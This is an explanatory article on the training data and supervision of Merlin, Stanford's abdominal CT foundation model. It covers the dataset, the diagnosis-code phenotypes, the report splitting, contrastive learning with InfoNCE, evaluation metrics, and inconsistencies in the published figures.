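# Training data and supervision of Merlin, Stanford's abdominal CT model

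## Background: CT scans, hospital records and learning from paired data

Merlin is a machine-learning model that interprets three-dimensional computed tomography (CT) scans of the abdomen. Researchers at Stanford University trained it on 15,331 scans from ordinary hospital care. Each scan came with the report a radiologist had written about it and the diagnosis codes the hospital had recorded for the same visit. Nobody labelled the scans specially for this training. The trained model can estimate whether a scan shows a particular abnormality and can match scans to reports. With further training, it can also draft report text, outline organs and estimate a patient's risk of some chronic diseases.

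Louis Blankemeier, who did the work as a Stanford graduate student, posted the first preprint, *Merlin* (2024), on 10 June 2024. *Nature* published the study on 4 March 2026, with Blankemeier and Ashwin Kumar as joint first authors and Akshay Chaudhari, a Stanford professor of radiology and biomedical data science, as senior author. The number of training scans stayed the same between the preprint and the *Nature* paper, but the testing grew. A second posting of the preprint later that June, *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), reported tests on 7,000 clinical scans from one outside institution. The *Nature* version covers 44,098 scans from three outside sites. By then, according to NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026), the group had made the model, its code and the dataset available to other researchers.

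The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the work through three of its institutes. The federal Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health and the Promedica Foundation also supported it. The *Merlin* paper states that no funder took part in the study's design, analysis or writing. The preprint lists authors from Stanford, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and hospitals in Brazil and Switzerland. None gave NIH as an affiliation, so it is inaccurate to say that a "Stanford/NIH team" built the model.

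### What an abdominal CT exam contains

A CT scanner sends a narrow beam of X-rays through the patient while rotating quickly around the body, and a computer converts the signals into two-dimensional cross-sections, or slices. Stacking the slices gives a three-dimensional image, according to *Computed Tomography* (2022), a fact sheet from NIH's biomedical imaging institute (NIBIB). One exam typically includes several series of slices, and the stack from a single series is called a CT volume. An abdominal series can have 300 slices or more. At a common size of 512 by 512 points per slice, a 300-slice volume contains about 79 million numbers.

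Each number is a value in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale for how strongly a material weakens the X-ray beam. If μ is the material's attenuation coefficient, the measure of that weakening, then

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

On the Hounsfield scale used in CT, water is 0, air is −1000, and a tissue that weakens the X-ray beam 5% more than water is about +50. Many soft tissues in the abdomen have similar values, which makes a tumour hard to tell from the organ around it. Radiology staff often address this by injecting a contrast agent, a liquid that absorbs X-rays strongly, and scanning as it spreads through the body.

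The time between the contrast injection and the scan affects which diseases are visible. In one protocol, described in *Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, the arterial phase comes 25 to 30 seconds after the injection, the venous phase at 70 to 100 seconds and the delayed phase at 5 to 10 minutes. Some liver cancers brighten only in the late arterial phase, according to *A two-step automatic identification of contrast phases for abdominal CT images*, while the portal venous phase (when contrast has reached the liver through the portal vein) and the delayed phase are better for lesions with a poor blood supply. About 97% of the volumes in Merlin's dataset come from the portal venous phase. A radiologist may have had other phases to look at too, so a report can describe something that the paired volume shows poorly.

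Blankemeier and colleagues write that a radiologist often takes 20 minutes to read an abdominal exam, which looks slightly high next to measurements from one Swiss hospital. In *Time Is Money*, Sexauer and Bestler (2022) used dictation timestamps from University Hospital Basel, with a statistical model to remove interruptions, and estimated a mean of 17.9 minutes over 22,805 abdominal CTs. When two radiologists timed themselves directly on 57 abdominal exams, the mean was 15.8 minutes. In *Radiologist Productivity Analytics*, Udare, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) reviewed 3,602 abdominal and pelvic CT reports by 33 radiologists and found differences in speed between radiologists that specialist training did not explain.

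Americans have more than 85 million CT scans a year, about a quarter of them abdominal. At the Basel reading pace, reading the abdominal scans alone would take over six million hours a year, or about 200 hours for each of the country's roughly 32,000 active radiologists.

### Hospital records in place of hand-made labels

Supervision is the information that specifies, during training, what a model should output. In medical imaging, experts have usually provided it by labelling images by hand, either with a yes or no for one disease or with an outline around an organ or tumour. Each new task then needs new labels and often a new model.

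Labelling scans by hand is slow. Alibaba's DAMO Academy, which developed a later abdominal CT model called RADAR, says in a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), that single-disease models are costly, depend heavily on hand labelling and usually take two years to develop. DAMO is promoting an alternative, so the two-year figure deserves some caution, but a rough calculation suggests a similar burden. At the Basel pace, one radiologist would need about 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to read Merlin's 15,331 training scans once, not counting any time spent outlining.

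Stanford's radiologists had already read the scans and written reports on them as part of patient care. The two main parts of a radiology report are the findings section, which describes each organ in turn, and the shorter impressions section, which states the main conclusions. The hospital had also recorded each patient's diagnoses as ICD codes, a standard set of codes used largely for billing. Training on these existing records adds no labelling cost.

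Hospital records match a scan less exactly than a hand-drawn outline does. A radiologist writes the report while looking at the scan, so most of its statements concern things visible there, but it includes only what the radiologist noticed and thought worth writing. Blankemeier and colleagues cite research that abdominal CTs contain early signs of disease that routinely go unreported. Diagnosis codes are less closely tied to the image than reports are, because they describe the patient's visit rather than the scan. For example, one code in the dataset denotes a personal history of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which may have left no trace in the abdomen. Training on labels that are only loosely tied to the image is called weak supervision.

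The codes can still add information that the report lacks. A doctor may diagnose kidney disease from a blood test, and the diagnosis then enters the record even if the radiologist wrote nothing about the kidneys. If the disease has subtly changed the image, the model could learn to detect that change from the code but not from the report. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens often enough to matter.

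### Contrastive learning and foundation models

A diagnosis code converts easily into a yes-or-no target, but a report is a few hundred words of prose with no single correct answer. The usual way to train on such text is contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of matching images and texts together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The best-known example is CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021 and trained on images and captions from the internet.

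Suppose a training batch holds four scans and their four reports. A neural network called an image encoder turns each scan into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder does the same for each report. The training program compares every scan with every report, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Of the 16 pairings, 4 are right and 12 are wrong, and the program adjusts both encoders so that the right ones score higher. If only one of the four reports mentions an enlarged spleen, that report is easier to match to its scan when the image embedding reflects spleen size. Training on many batches therefore pushes the image encoder to represent features like this one, even though nobody has labeled the scans for them.

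The method treats every other report in the batch as a mismatch for a given scan, which is not always true. Two patients with unremarkable abdomens may have nearly interchangeable reports, but training still pushes each patient's scan away from the other's report.

Hospitals produce images with matching text every day, so CLIP's training method is easy to apply to medicine, and by 2024 several groups had used it in radiology. Most of their models handled two-dimensional images such as chest X-rays. CT is harder because one example can contain more than 300 slices and a report of more than 300 words, and the hospitals that hold the data often lack the computing power to train on it. Merlin's developers set out to train on whole CT volumes, together with reports and diagnosis codes, using a single graphics processor.

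This general first stage is called pretraining. A foundation model has been pretrained on a large and varied dataset, and others can then adapt it to many tasks. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) describes the training data of foundation models as "unlabeled". This is only partly accurate for Merlin because, although nobody made labels for the project, a diagnosis code is a label, and a report contains dozens of labels in sentence form.

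Merlin's training dataset is also small by current standards. *RADAR*, which *Science* published in September 2026, learned from the reports of more than 400,000 abdominal CT exams, again without manual annotation. In November 2026, *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) presented Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly one million brain-imaging studies from routine care. Merlin is more interesting for its detailed experiments on what each kind of record contributes than for its scale.

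### How researchers test a trained model

In zero-shot classification, a model performs a task without training on labels for it. To test for ascites, which is fluid in the abdominal cavity, Merlin's developers wrote phrases such as "large volume ascites present" and "no ascites" and passed them through the text encoder. They compared the scan's embedding with the embeddings of both sets of phrases. If the average similarity is, for example, 0.31 for the "present" phrases and 0.24 for the "absent" ones, the scan is classified as positive. Good results require both encoders to capture the finding and to produce similar embeddings for matching scans and phrases.

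A linear probe uses only the image encoder. The researcher freezes the encoder's weights and trains a single-layer classifier on its embeddings with labelled examples. This classifier can do little more than weight and add the numbers in the embedding, so its score mainly reflects what the encoder learned in pretraining. Full fine-tuning continues to train all of the model's weights on the new task. It often gives the best performance, but it makes it harder to tell how much pretraining contributed, because the model can learn during fine-tuning what it didn't learn before.

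The correct answers in most of Merlin's classification tests also come from reports or diagnosis codes. A high score therefore means close agreement with the hospital's records, including any mistakes in them.

Two metrics recur in these tests. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's positive calls that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds. Take 100 scans, 20 of which show gallstones, and a model that flags 25 scans and is right about 15. Its precision is 15/25 = 0.60 and its recall is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

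F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Whether an F1 score is good depends on how common the finding is. A program that answers "yes" to all 100 of these scans has a precision of 0.20, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. If half of the scans were positive, its F1 would be 0.67. Merlin's developers balanced positives and negatives in their zero-shot test, so 0.67 is a sensible baseline for F1 scores there, and those scores are not directly comparable with F1 scores on an unbalanced set.

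The other metric, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two patients with a disease get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a sick patient and a healthy one, the sick patient has the higher score in five (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

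Merlin's average AUROC for predicting 692 phenotypes, which are clinically meaningful groups of diagnosis codes, is 0.812. NIH's press release of 4 March 2026 correctly explained this as picking the likelier of two scans over 81% of the time. Two weeks later, NIH called the same result "more than 81% accuracy", but accuracy is the share of all cases that a model gets right, and it depends on the cut-off between yes and no. For the five patients above, accuracy is 60% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 80% with a cut-off of 0.35, while the AUROC is 0.83 in both cases. The gap can be much wider for rare diseases. If 10 patients in 1,000 have a condition, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate and has an AUROC of 0.5.

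## The scans, reports and diagnosis codes in the dataset

All of Merlin's training data come from one academic medical centre, Stanford's. The developers collected consecutive abdominal CT exams from December 2012 to October 2018, without selecting cases for being typical or easy to read. The dataset contains 25,528 CT volumes from 18,321 patients, with the matching reports and diagnosis codes.

An institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on people, approved the study and waived informed consent because the records already existed. To support this reuse, the *Merlin* paper cites a 2020 framework by David Larson and colleagues, who argue that existing clinical data should serve future patients. Two of the framework's five authors, Nigam Shah and Curtis Langlotz, also co-wrote the Merlin paper.

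### From hospital exam to training example

Stanford found the exams by searching its research data repository for nine billing codes, according to Johns Hopkins University's *Merlin Plus*, a later addition to the dataset. The codes cover CT of the abdomen, the pelvis or both, so "abdominal" is slightly imprecise.

The developers kept only one series from each exam, the one with the most slices, because they expected it to carry the most information. The average volume has 416 slices. If these were 3 mm apart, they would cover 1.25 metres, far more than an abdomen and pelvis, so the typical spacing must be closer to 1 mm.

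Choosing a series by slice count ignores the contrast agent, so the longest series could have been taken before the injection. The developers checked for this with an open-source program that identifies the contrast phase from the image, because the phase recorded in the image files was often missing or wrong. The program classified 97% of the volumes as portal venous, 2.4% as delayed, 0.45% as arterial and only 0.26%, or about 66 volumes, as having no contrast.

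Surprisingly few of the scans used to train Merlin are identified as non-contrast. Three of the nine billing codes are for exams without contrast, which doctors routinely order for suspected kidney stones, and more than a third of the patients came through emergency services. The program may have misclassified some volumes, or the developers may have applied a filter they don't describe.

The developers extracted the findings section of each report for training and kept the impressions section for testing. The average findings section is 394 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about a fifth exceed 512 tokens.

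Stanford's radiologists all used the same template for negative findings, so thousands of reports describe a normal organ in identical words. This makes the reports easy to process automatically, but a default entry can stay in a report where it is wrong. The developers reproduce one report on a patient who had recently had a Whipple procedure, which removes part of the pancreas. The report still contains the template's "pancreas: normal" and mentions the surgery further down, in the entry for the bowel. The *Merlin* paper does not estimate how often this happens.

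The developers collected every diagnosis code the hospital assigned during the visit in which each scan was taken. American hospitals switched from the ninth edition of the ICD to the tenth in October 2015, midway through the collection period, so the dataset contains both. It has 954,013 ICD-9 entries, drawn from 5,686 different codes, and 2,041,280 ICD-10 entries, drawn from 10,867. The developers later grouped these 16,553 codes into 1,692 phenotypes.

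Training scans have an average of 120 code entries each, far more than the number of diseases a patient is likely to have. An American hospital's insurance claim has room for only 25 diagnoses. The most likely explanation is that staff entered the same diagnosis several times during a stay, although the published totals aren't enough to confirm this. Patients who spent weeks in hospital probably also have far more entries than those who came in for a single scan.

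### Training, validation and test splits

The developers used 60% of the volumes for training, 20% for validation (checking the model and choosing settings during development) and 20% for testing. The averages in the last three rows are calculated from the published totals.

| | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,010 | 3,644 | 3,667 | 18,321 |
| CT volumes | 15,331 | 5,060 | 5,137 | 25,528 |
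| Slices | 6,387,231 | 2,099,217 | 2,142,061 | 10,628,509 |
| Tokens in findings sections | 6,036,645 | 1,985,925 | 2,029,001 | 10,051,571 |
| ICD-9 codes | 577,998 | 178,194 | 197,821 | 954,013 |
| ICD-10 codes | 1,261,561 | 379,733 | 399,986 | 2,041,280 |
| All codes | 1,839,559 | 557,927 | 597,807 | 2,995,293 |
| Slices per volume | 417 | 415 | 417 | 416 |
| Tokens per report | 394 | 392 | 395 | 394 |
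| Codes per volume | 120 | 110 | 116 | 117 |

The supervision for a typical training volume amounts to roughly a page of text and a list of codes, many of them probably duplicates.

Many patients had more than one scan, and two scans of the same person share anatomy, old surgery, implants and chronic diseases. If one were in the training split and the other in the test split, the model could do well on the test scan partly because it had memorised the training scan. The standard precaution is to keep all of a patient's scans in the same split.

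The *Merlin* paper is confusing about how each patient's scans were assigned to splits. It states that the developers ensured that "multiple CTs from a single patient do not exist in a single split". Read literally, this would spread a patient's scans across the splits, which is what they needed to avoid.

The patient counts show that the sentence is badly worded. The training split has 15,331 volumes from only 11,010 patients, so it contains several scans of some people. The patient counts for the three splits add up to 18,321, the number of patients in the whole dataset, so no patient has scans in more than one split. Anyone who did would be counted twice, and the sum would be larger.

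### Whom the data represent

The patients' mean age was 53.8 years (standard deviation 19.5). The shares below are of all 18,321 patients, including a few with no entry for sex or race and 688 who fall outside the four care settings.

| | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 10,254 | 56.0% |
| Male | 8,065 | 44.0% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 8,660 | 47.3% |
| Asian | 2,673 | 14.6% |
| Black | 952 | 5.2% |
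| Hispanic White | 515 | 2.8% |
| Pacific Islander | 294 | 1.6% |
| Native American | 65 | 0.4% |
| Race or ethnicity unknown | 5,127 | 28.0% |
| Inpatient | 6,834 | 37.3% |
| Emergency services | 6,388 | 34.9% |
| Outpatient | 2,959 | 16.2% |
| Observation (a short stay for monitoring) | 1,452 | 7.9% |

The large "unknown" group makes it hard to tell how under-represented some populations are, most clearly Hispanic patients. About a quarter of residents of Santa Clara County, where Stanford's hospital is, identified as Hispanic or Latino in the 2020 census, but the dataset records 2.8% of patients as Hispanic. It has no category for Hispanic patients who are not White, and many Hispanic patients may be among the 5,127 unknowns, so their true share could be anywhere from very low to roughly in line with the county.

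The smallest groups have too few patients to measure how well the model works for them, except on the most common conditions. A fifth of the dataset, the size of the test split, would contain about 13 Native American patients and 59 Pacific Islanders.

The data also lean towards acutely ill patients. Inpatients and emergency patients make up 72% of the dataset, and 68% of cases in the test split have a code from the abdominal pain group. Outpatients, including those having routine follow-up scans, are a minority. Merlin was therefore trained on relatively few examples of the mild or silent disease that a scan might find by chance in someone who feels well.

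Merlin's dataset adds to an existing geographic imbalance in abdominal CT data. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (2025) reviewed 46 public collections and found that 75.3% of their data came from North America and Europe.

GE HealthCare machines produced 61% of the training and validation volumes and Siemens machines 39%. Two volumes came from Philips machines and none from Canon. The X-ray tube voltage, which affects image noise and contrast, was 100 or 120 kilovolts for nearly all the scans. Almost every volume with a recorded slice thickness has slices of 3 mm or less.

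The test split has nearly the same mix of machines and settings as the training data, and its reports follow the same template. Good scores on it are evidence that Merlin works on new Stanford patients, but little evidence of how it would perform at a hospital with other scanners, such as the outside test site where Canon machines took 96% of the scans.

### Published figures that disagree

NIH said in a press release that Merlin had trained on "nearly one million diagnostic codes", and repeated the figure in a research summary two weeks later. The developers counted 1,839,559 codes in the training split. NIH's figure probably comes from the 954,013 ICD-9 codes, in which case it leaves out the more numerous ICD-10 codes and includes validation and test data. The developers' figure is the better one to use because it is the sum of the two training counts in their split table.

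Accounts also differ on where the patients came from. Johns Hopkins University says the scans came from the Stanford Hospital Emergency Department, but the *Merlin* paper attributes only 35% of patients to emergency services. Some of the inpatients probably arrived through the emergency department, which would narrow the gap, but the 2,959 outpatients are hard to reconcile with the Johns Hopkins description. The paper's breakdown deserves more weight because it is more detailed and comes from the group that collected the data.

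The paper also contains two smaller internal mismatches. Its summary of scanner characteristics covers 20,332 training and validation volumes, but the split table lists 20,391; the missing 59 may have had incomplete image records. The paper also gives two sizes for one outside hospital's abdominal test set, 25,986 and 25,997, and only the first fits the stated total of 44,098 external scans. None of these differences is large enough to affect a result.

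### The public release

When the developers posted the *Merlin* preprint in June 2024, they planned to release the dataset "pending manual removal of all protected health information". By the time the *Nature* version was published, they had manually reviewed and released 25,494 scans and the accompanying reports.

Hospitals store CT images as DICOM files, which have fields for details such as the patient's name and date of birth. Stanford converted each chosen series to NIfTI, a research format that holds little beyond the image and its geometry, and this removed the identifying fields. Identifying details are harder to remove automatically from reports because a name or date can appear anywhere in a sentence, so there is good reason for people to check them.

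The released set has 34 fewer volumes and four fewer patients (18,317) than the one in the Merlin paper. *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the released splits as 15,314 volumes for training, 5,055 for validation and 5,125 for testing, which are 17, 5 and 12 fewer than in the Merlin paper. The privacy review is the most likely cause, though the developers don't give one.

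A difference of 0.1% hardly matters for training, but it means "the Merlin test set" can refer to different groups of scans. The developers tested on 5,137 volumes. Outside groups can use at most 5,125, and Myronenko and colleagues found that only 5,082 of those had released labels for the 30 standard findings.

The Stanford Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI) distributes the dataset. Under AIMI's general terms, set out in *AIMI Shared Datasets*, researchers anywhere may use the centre's data free of charge for non-commercial work if they accept the data use terms and acknowledge the source. Companies need a licence to use the data commercially.

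### Whether the release includes the diagnosis codes

Repeating Merlin's training in full requires the scans, the reports and the diagnosis codes. Stanford appears to have released only the scans and the reports.

In their statement about the release, the developers mention CT images and radiology reports, as does Johns Hopkins University, which worked with the Stanford group on the data. PYCAD, a company that builds medical imaging software, gives the most detailed list, which covers the splits, the findings, labels for zero-shot classification and five-year disease prediction, and some demographic and scanner information. None of the three mentions diagnosis codes. This suggests the codes were not released, since it would be odd for everyone to overlook nearly three million of them. It isn't proof, particularly as PYCAD's list is second-hand.

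Privacy would be an understandable reason to withhold the diagnosis codes, because a long list of diagnoses can identify someone even without a name.

Some information from the codes is available indirectly. The labels for five-year disease prediction come from the codes but cover only six chronic diseases. The developers' software package, *Merlin*, also includes the trained phenotype classifier, so anyone with a scan can obtain the model's estimate for each phenotype. These estimates are a poor substitute for the codes, because a new model trained on them would also learn Merlin's mistakes.

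Outside groups can therefore repeat the training that uses reports. To repeat the training that uses diagnosis codes, they need a hospital's own records, so they would be testing the method on different patients.

### Merlin Plus: organ outlines from Johns Hopkins

The original dataset has no outlines of the organs in its scans. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University later added them in a collaboration with the Stanford group, under the name Merlin Plus. Merlin itself was not trained on these outlines.

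An outline of this kind assigns a label to every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. Merlin Plus has 44 classes, including the major organs, the eight segments of the liver, the head, body and tail of the pancreas, several blood vessels and ducts, and a stent in the bile duct. The classes include the prostate but not the uterus or ovaries, even though 56% of the patients in the dataset are women. There is also no class for tumours.

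Johns Hopkins University used AI models trained on more than 14,000 other CT scans to outline 44 structures in the dataset's scans, which would be impractical to do by hand for 25,494 volumes. The outlines are therefore predictions, and any model trained on them will inherit some errors. The download script stops at case 25,456, so if the numbering has no gaps, 38 of the released scans have no outlines.

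The immediate purpose was to support R-Super, a Johns Hopkins method for training models to outline tumours with help from radiology reports. A report might mention a lesion in the tail of the pancreas without marking it on the image. An outline of the tail lets a training program narrow down where the lesion is.

### Was it the largest abdominal CT collection?

NIH wrote in its press release that, according to the researchers, the dataset was "the largest collection of abdominal CT data to date". The claim is reasonable if limited to public data, but wrong as stated.

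Most public collections are much smaller than Merlin's. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* covers 46 of them, with a total of 50,256 studies, or about 1,100 each on average. Merlin's release is about half the size of that total. The review also reports that 59.1% of cases were reused. AbdomenAtlas, with 9,262 volumes, is called the largest "fully-annotated" abdominal CT dataset, but that claim is about organ outlines and doesn't conflict with Merlin's.

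*CancerVerse* comes closer, pairing abdominal and pelvic scans with radiologists' reports for 13 types of cancer. Myronenko and colleagues drew 22,720 scan-report pairs from it. The reports in those pairs were cancer-focused sections that don't mention most organs, so they are less useful than Stanford's for learning about the whole abdomen. CancerVerse is being released in stages and could become larger than Merlin's dataset.

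The *Merlin* paper describes a larger private collection. One of the outside hospitals that tested the model supplied 25,986 abdominal CTs with reports, 458 more than Stanford's entire collection.

Some much larger datasets mix body regions. Myronenko and colleagues describe MedVL-CT69K, which has 272,124 scans of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and other areas, and a set of 282,963 CT examples of the head, chest and abdomen used for Google's MedGemma 1.5. They don't say how many of these are abdominal, but a tenth of either set would exceed Merlin's total. RADAR's 400,000 abdominal exams clearly exceed it, although that study appeared six months after NIH's announcement.

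In March 2026, Merlin's dataset was probably the largest public collection of abdominal CT scans with full radiology reports.

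## How diagnosis codes and reports became training targets

Merlin's developers converted each scan's diagnosis codes into 1,692 yes-or-no labels, and its report into passages of text that the model learned to match to the scan. Software did both conversions, using a published table for the codes and text-matching rules for the reports.

### From ICD codes to phenotypes

Training directly on ICD codes would have split the same disease into several labels. For example, type 2 diabetes with kidney damage is 250.40 in ICD-9 and E11.21 in ICD-10. The code a patient received depends mainly on whether the visit was before or after October 2015, which can't be determined from the patient's anatomy.

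The developers merged such codes using the PheWAS phecode mapping, a table researchers built for phenome-wide association studies (PheWAS), which test a genetic variant against many diseases at once. The mapping reduced the dataset's 16,553 distinct codes to 1,692 phenotypes, or about ten codes per phenotype.

Some of the codes worth grouping differ in meaning. The *Merlin* paper gives the example of ICD-9 code V12.55, a personal history of pulmonary embolism, and code 415, acute pulmonary heart disease, which the developers reason may look similar on a scan. That is plausible where the disease left lasting damage, but less so for a clot that dissolved years ago.

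Phenotypes form a hierarchy, with specific ones such as "type 2 diabetes with renal manifestations" below general ones such as "diabetes mellitus". If a patient is positive for a specific phenotype, the developers also mark every broader phenotype above it as positive. Take an invented visit in 2017, during which the hospital entered one diabetes code on four different days and a gallstone code once:

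| ICD-10 code | Phenotype | Broader phenotypes that also become positive |
|---|---|---|
| E11.21 (entered four times) | Type 2 diabetes with renal manifestations | Type 2 diabetes; diabetes mellitus |
| K80.20 (entered once) | Gallstones | Gallstones and gallbladder inflammation |

The four diabetes entries count once. The scan's label is a vector of 1,692 numbers, five of them 1 and the rest 0. If a diagnosis didn't also set the broader categories above it to 1, the same patient would have a 0 for diabetes.

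A real scan has more positives than this, but far fewer than its raw code count. The 691 phenotypes with more than 20 positive cases in the test split have a mean prevalence of 3.1%, or about 21 positives per scan. The remaining thousand or so phenotypes have at most 20 positive cases each, so together they add no more than four per scan. The average test scan therefore has between 21 and 25 positive phenotypes but 116 code entries. Grouping codes into phenotypes explains some of the difference, but the gap is also consistent with many of the entries being repeats.

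The same figures show that rare diseases have few training examples. The training split is about three times the size of the test split, so roughly a thousand of the 1,692 phenotypes probably have no more than about 60 positive training scans.

### Training on the phenotypes

For each scan, the model outputs a probability p_k for every phenotype k. The training program compares it with the label y_k, which is 1 or 0, using a loss called binary cross-entropy:

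L_codes = −(1/K) × Σ_k [ y_k ln p_k + (1 − y_k) ln(1 − p_k) ]

K is 1,692, the sum runs over all the phenotypes, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a positive label, only the first term counts. If the scan has the gallstone label and the model gives gallstones a probability of 0.9, the loss for that phenotype is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30. For a negative label, only the second term counts, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30 and a probability of 0.1 gives 0.11. Each phenotype is a separate yes-or-no question, so a scan can be positive for any number of them.

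The formula cannot represent an unknown label. If gallstones are plainly visible on a scan but nobody entered the code, the label is 0. A model that correctly gives gallstones a probability of 0.9 then gets a loss of 2.30, and training pushes the probability down.

### How reliable the codes are as labels

The developers describe the phenotypes as weak supervision, and some are only loosely related to the image. The most common group, abdominal pain, is a symptom with many possible causes, some of which don't show up on CT. The codes also cover the whole hospital visit, so a patient who developed pneumonia a week after the scan, during the same stay, would still be labeled positive for it.

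Codes can also be missing. A 0 means only that nobody recorded the diagnosis during that visit, and someone who comes in for a single outpatient scan may have long-standing diseases that appear only in the records of other visits. Some recorded diagnoses are uncertain, because American coding rules require hospitals to code an inpatient's "probable" or "suspected" diagnosis at discharge as if the patient had it. Inpatients make up 37% of Merlin's dataset.

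Blankemeier and colleagues do not measure how often Stanford's codes are wrong. They acknowledge that incorrect coding leads to billing errors and denied claims, citing Sheila Kusnoor and colleagues' 2020 review of the move to ICD-10, and suggest that Merlin could help hospitals choose the right codes. But a model trained on a hospital's codes would be poorly suited to checking them, because it would have learned any mistake the hospital makes regularly.

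The evidence that phecodes work on average is better. In the 2013 study that the developers cite for the mapping, Joshua Denny and colleagues used codes from the records of 13,835 patients to look for already established links between genes and diseases. They found 51 of the 77 links (66%) that they had enough patients to detect. Codes full of random errors could not have reproduced so many. But the result is only weak evidence about the error rate of any single label, and genetic studies usually require codes on at least two different days before they count a patient as a case, while Merlin's labels come from a single visit.

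The errors matter less if they are random. Suppose staff code only 70% of the patients whose scans show gallstones, and the omissions are unrelated to the image. Binary cross-entropy is then lowest when the model gives scans with gallstones a probability of 0.7. That is too low, but these scans still rank above scans without gallstones, and AUROC depends only on the ranking.

Systematic errors are more worrying. Seriously ill patients stay in the hospital longer and probably collect more codes, and their scans are more likely to show drains and feeding tubes. A model could learn to raise its estimates for dozens of phenotypes whenever it detects a tube. The test labels come from the same kind of codes, so this shortcut would raise the test score too.

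To look for shortcuts, the developers altered scans until the model's estimate for a phenotype fell, then examined what had changed. The alterations shrank the fluid around the left lung in one scan and an enlarged spleen in another. These are the right features, but they come from two chosen examples of conditions with an obvious appearance, and the model had also learned about both conditions from reports. The experiment provides little evidence that the model avoids shortcuts for phenotypes such as hypertension, where nobody knows in advance which features it should use.

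### Splitting reports into 12 regions

Training used only the findings section of each report. If that section were left whole, the model might match a report to its scan from a few striking phrases and ignore the rest. Users also test the finished model with short prompts such as "no ascites", which look nothing like a 394-token report.

Merlin's developers used report splitting, which meant dividing the findings section by anatomical region and training the model on one region at a time. The 12 regions are the lower chest, the liver with the bile ducts, the gallbladder, the spleen, the pancreas, the adrenal glands, the kidneys with the ureters, the digestive tract, the peritoneal cavity (the space around the abdominal organs), the pelvic organs, the blood vessels with the lymph nodes, and the bones and muscles.

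Training alternates between full reports and single regions. On one step, the program pairs each scan in the batch with its full findings section. On the next, it pairs every scan with its text for the same region, such as the spleen, and the region changes with each regional step. If a batch mixed regions, the model could reject many wrong texts because they described another organ. When all 18 texts describe spleens, the model has to match them using differences between the spleens in the scans.

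Merlin still trained on full reports far more often than on the text for any one region. A pass through 15,331 scans in batches of 18 takes 852 steps. Half of those steps use regional text, which is about 35 steps per region. The paper implies that Merlin trained for 100 passes. If the regions rotated evenly, a typical scan was paired with its full report about 50 times and with its spleen text about four times.

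The program finds the regions with regular expressions (text-matching patterns). Stanford's report template made this practical, but the headings still vary. Of two sample reports in the paper, one has a "bowel" entry where the other has "gastrointestinal tract", and both have an entry for the abdominal wall, which is not among the 12 regions. When the patterns fail to find a region in a report, the program pairs the scan with the full report, although the rest of the batch uses single-organ descriptions. The developers don't report how often this happened.

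Splitting reports also removes context that could correct a mistake. The full report on the patient who had a Whipple procedure mentions the operation. But on a pancreas step, the only text paired with that scan is the template's mistaken "pancreas: normal", so the model is trained to match a surgically altered pancreas with a description of a healthy one.

### A text encoder for long reports

The text encoder has to accept the full findings section on every other step. Of two models the developers used for comparison, OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, accepts only 77 tokens, and BiomedCLIP, which Microsoft trained on biomedical papers, accepts only 256. OpenCLIP's limit covers only a fifth of an average findings section and would often cut the text off at the liver. Even a limit of 512 tokens, common in language models of this type, would truncate 21% of the sections. Truncation would mostly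 remove the end of the template, which usually covers the lymph nodes and bones.

Merlin encodes text with Clinical Longformer, a language model that was pretrained on clinical notes and accepts up to 4,096 tokens. An ordinary transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Longformer compares most tokens only with nearby ones, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the length. Clinical Longformer turns each text into an embedding of 512 numbers, the same size as the image encoder's embedding of the scan.

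### Matching scans and texts with InfoNCE

The contrastive part of the training uses a loss called InfoNCE, the same one as CLIP. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between scan i and text j in a batch of N pairs. The program first converts the similarities for scan i into probabilities:

p_ij = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_m exp(s_im / τ)

The sum runs over all N texts. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The loss for scan i is −ln p_ii, which is low when the scan's own text gets most of the probability. The program averages this loss over the batch, repeats the calculation in the other direction (choosing a scan for each text) and takes the mean of the two results.

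Suppose a gallbladder step has three scans. The gallbladder is missing from scan A after surgery, normal in scan B and full of stones in scan C. With τ = 0.1, the similarities and the resulting losses might be:

| | "surgically absent" | "normal" | "gallstones" | Probability of own text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | **0.6** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Scan B | 0.2 | **0.5** | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
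| Scan C | 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.3** | 0.26 | 1.35 |

For scan A, the calculation is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³ + e²) = 403 / 431 = 0.94. The model also gets B right, but with less confidence. It gets C wrong because C is more similar to "normal" than to "gallstones". The mean loss over the three scans is 0.59, and in the other direction it is 0.61. The average of the two is 0.60, compared with ln 3 = 1.10 for a model that gives all three options equal probability.

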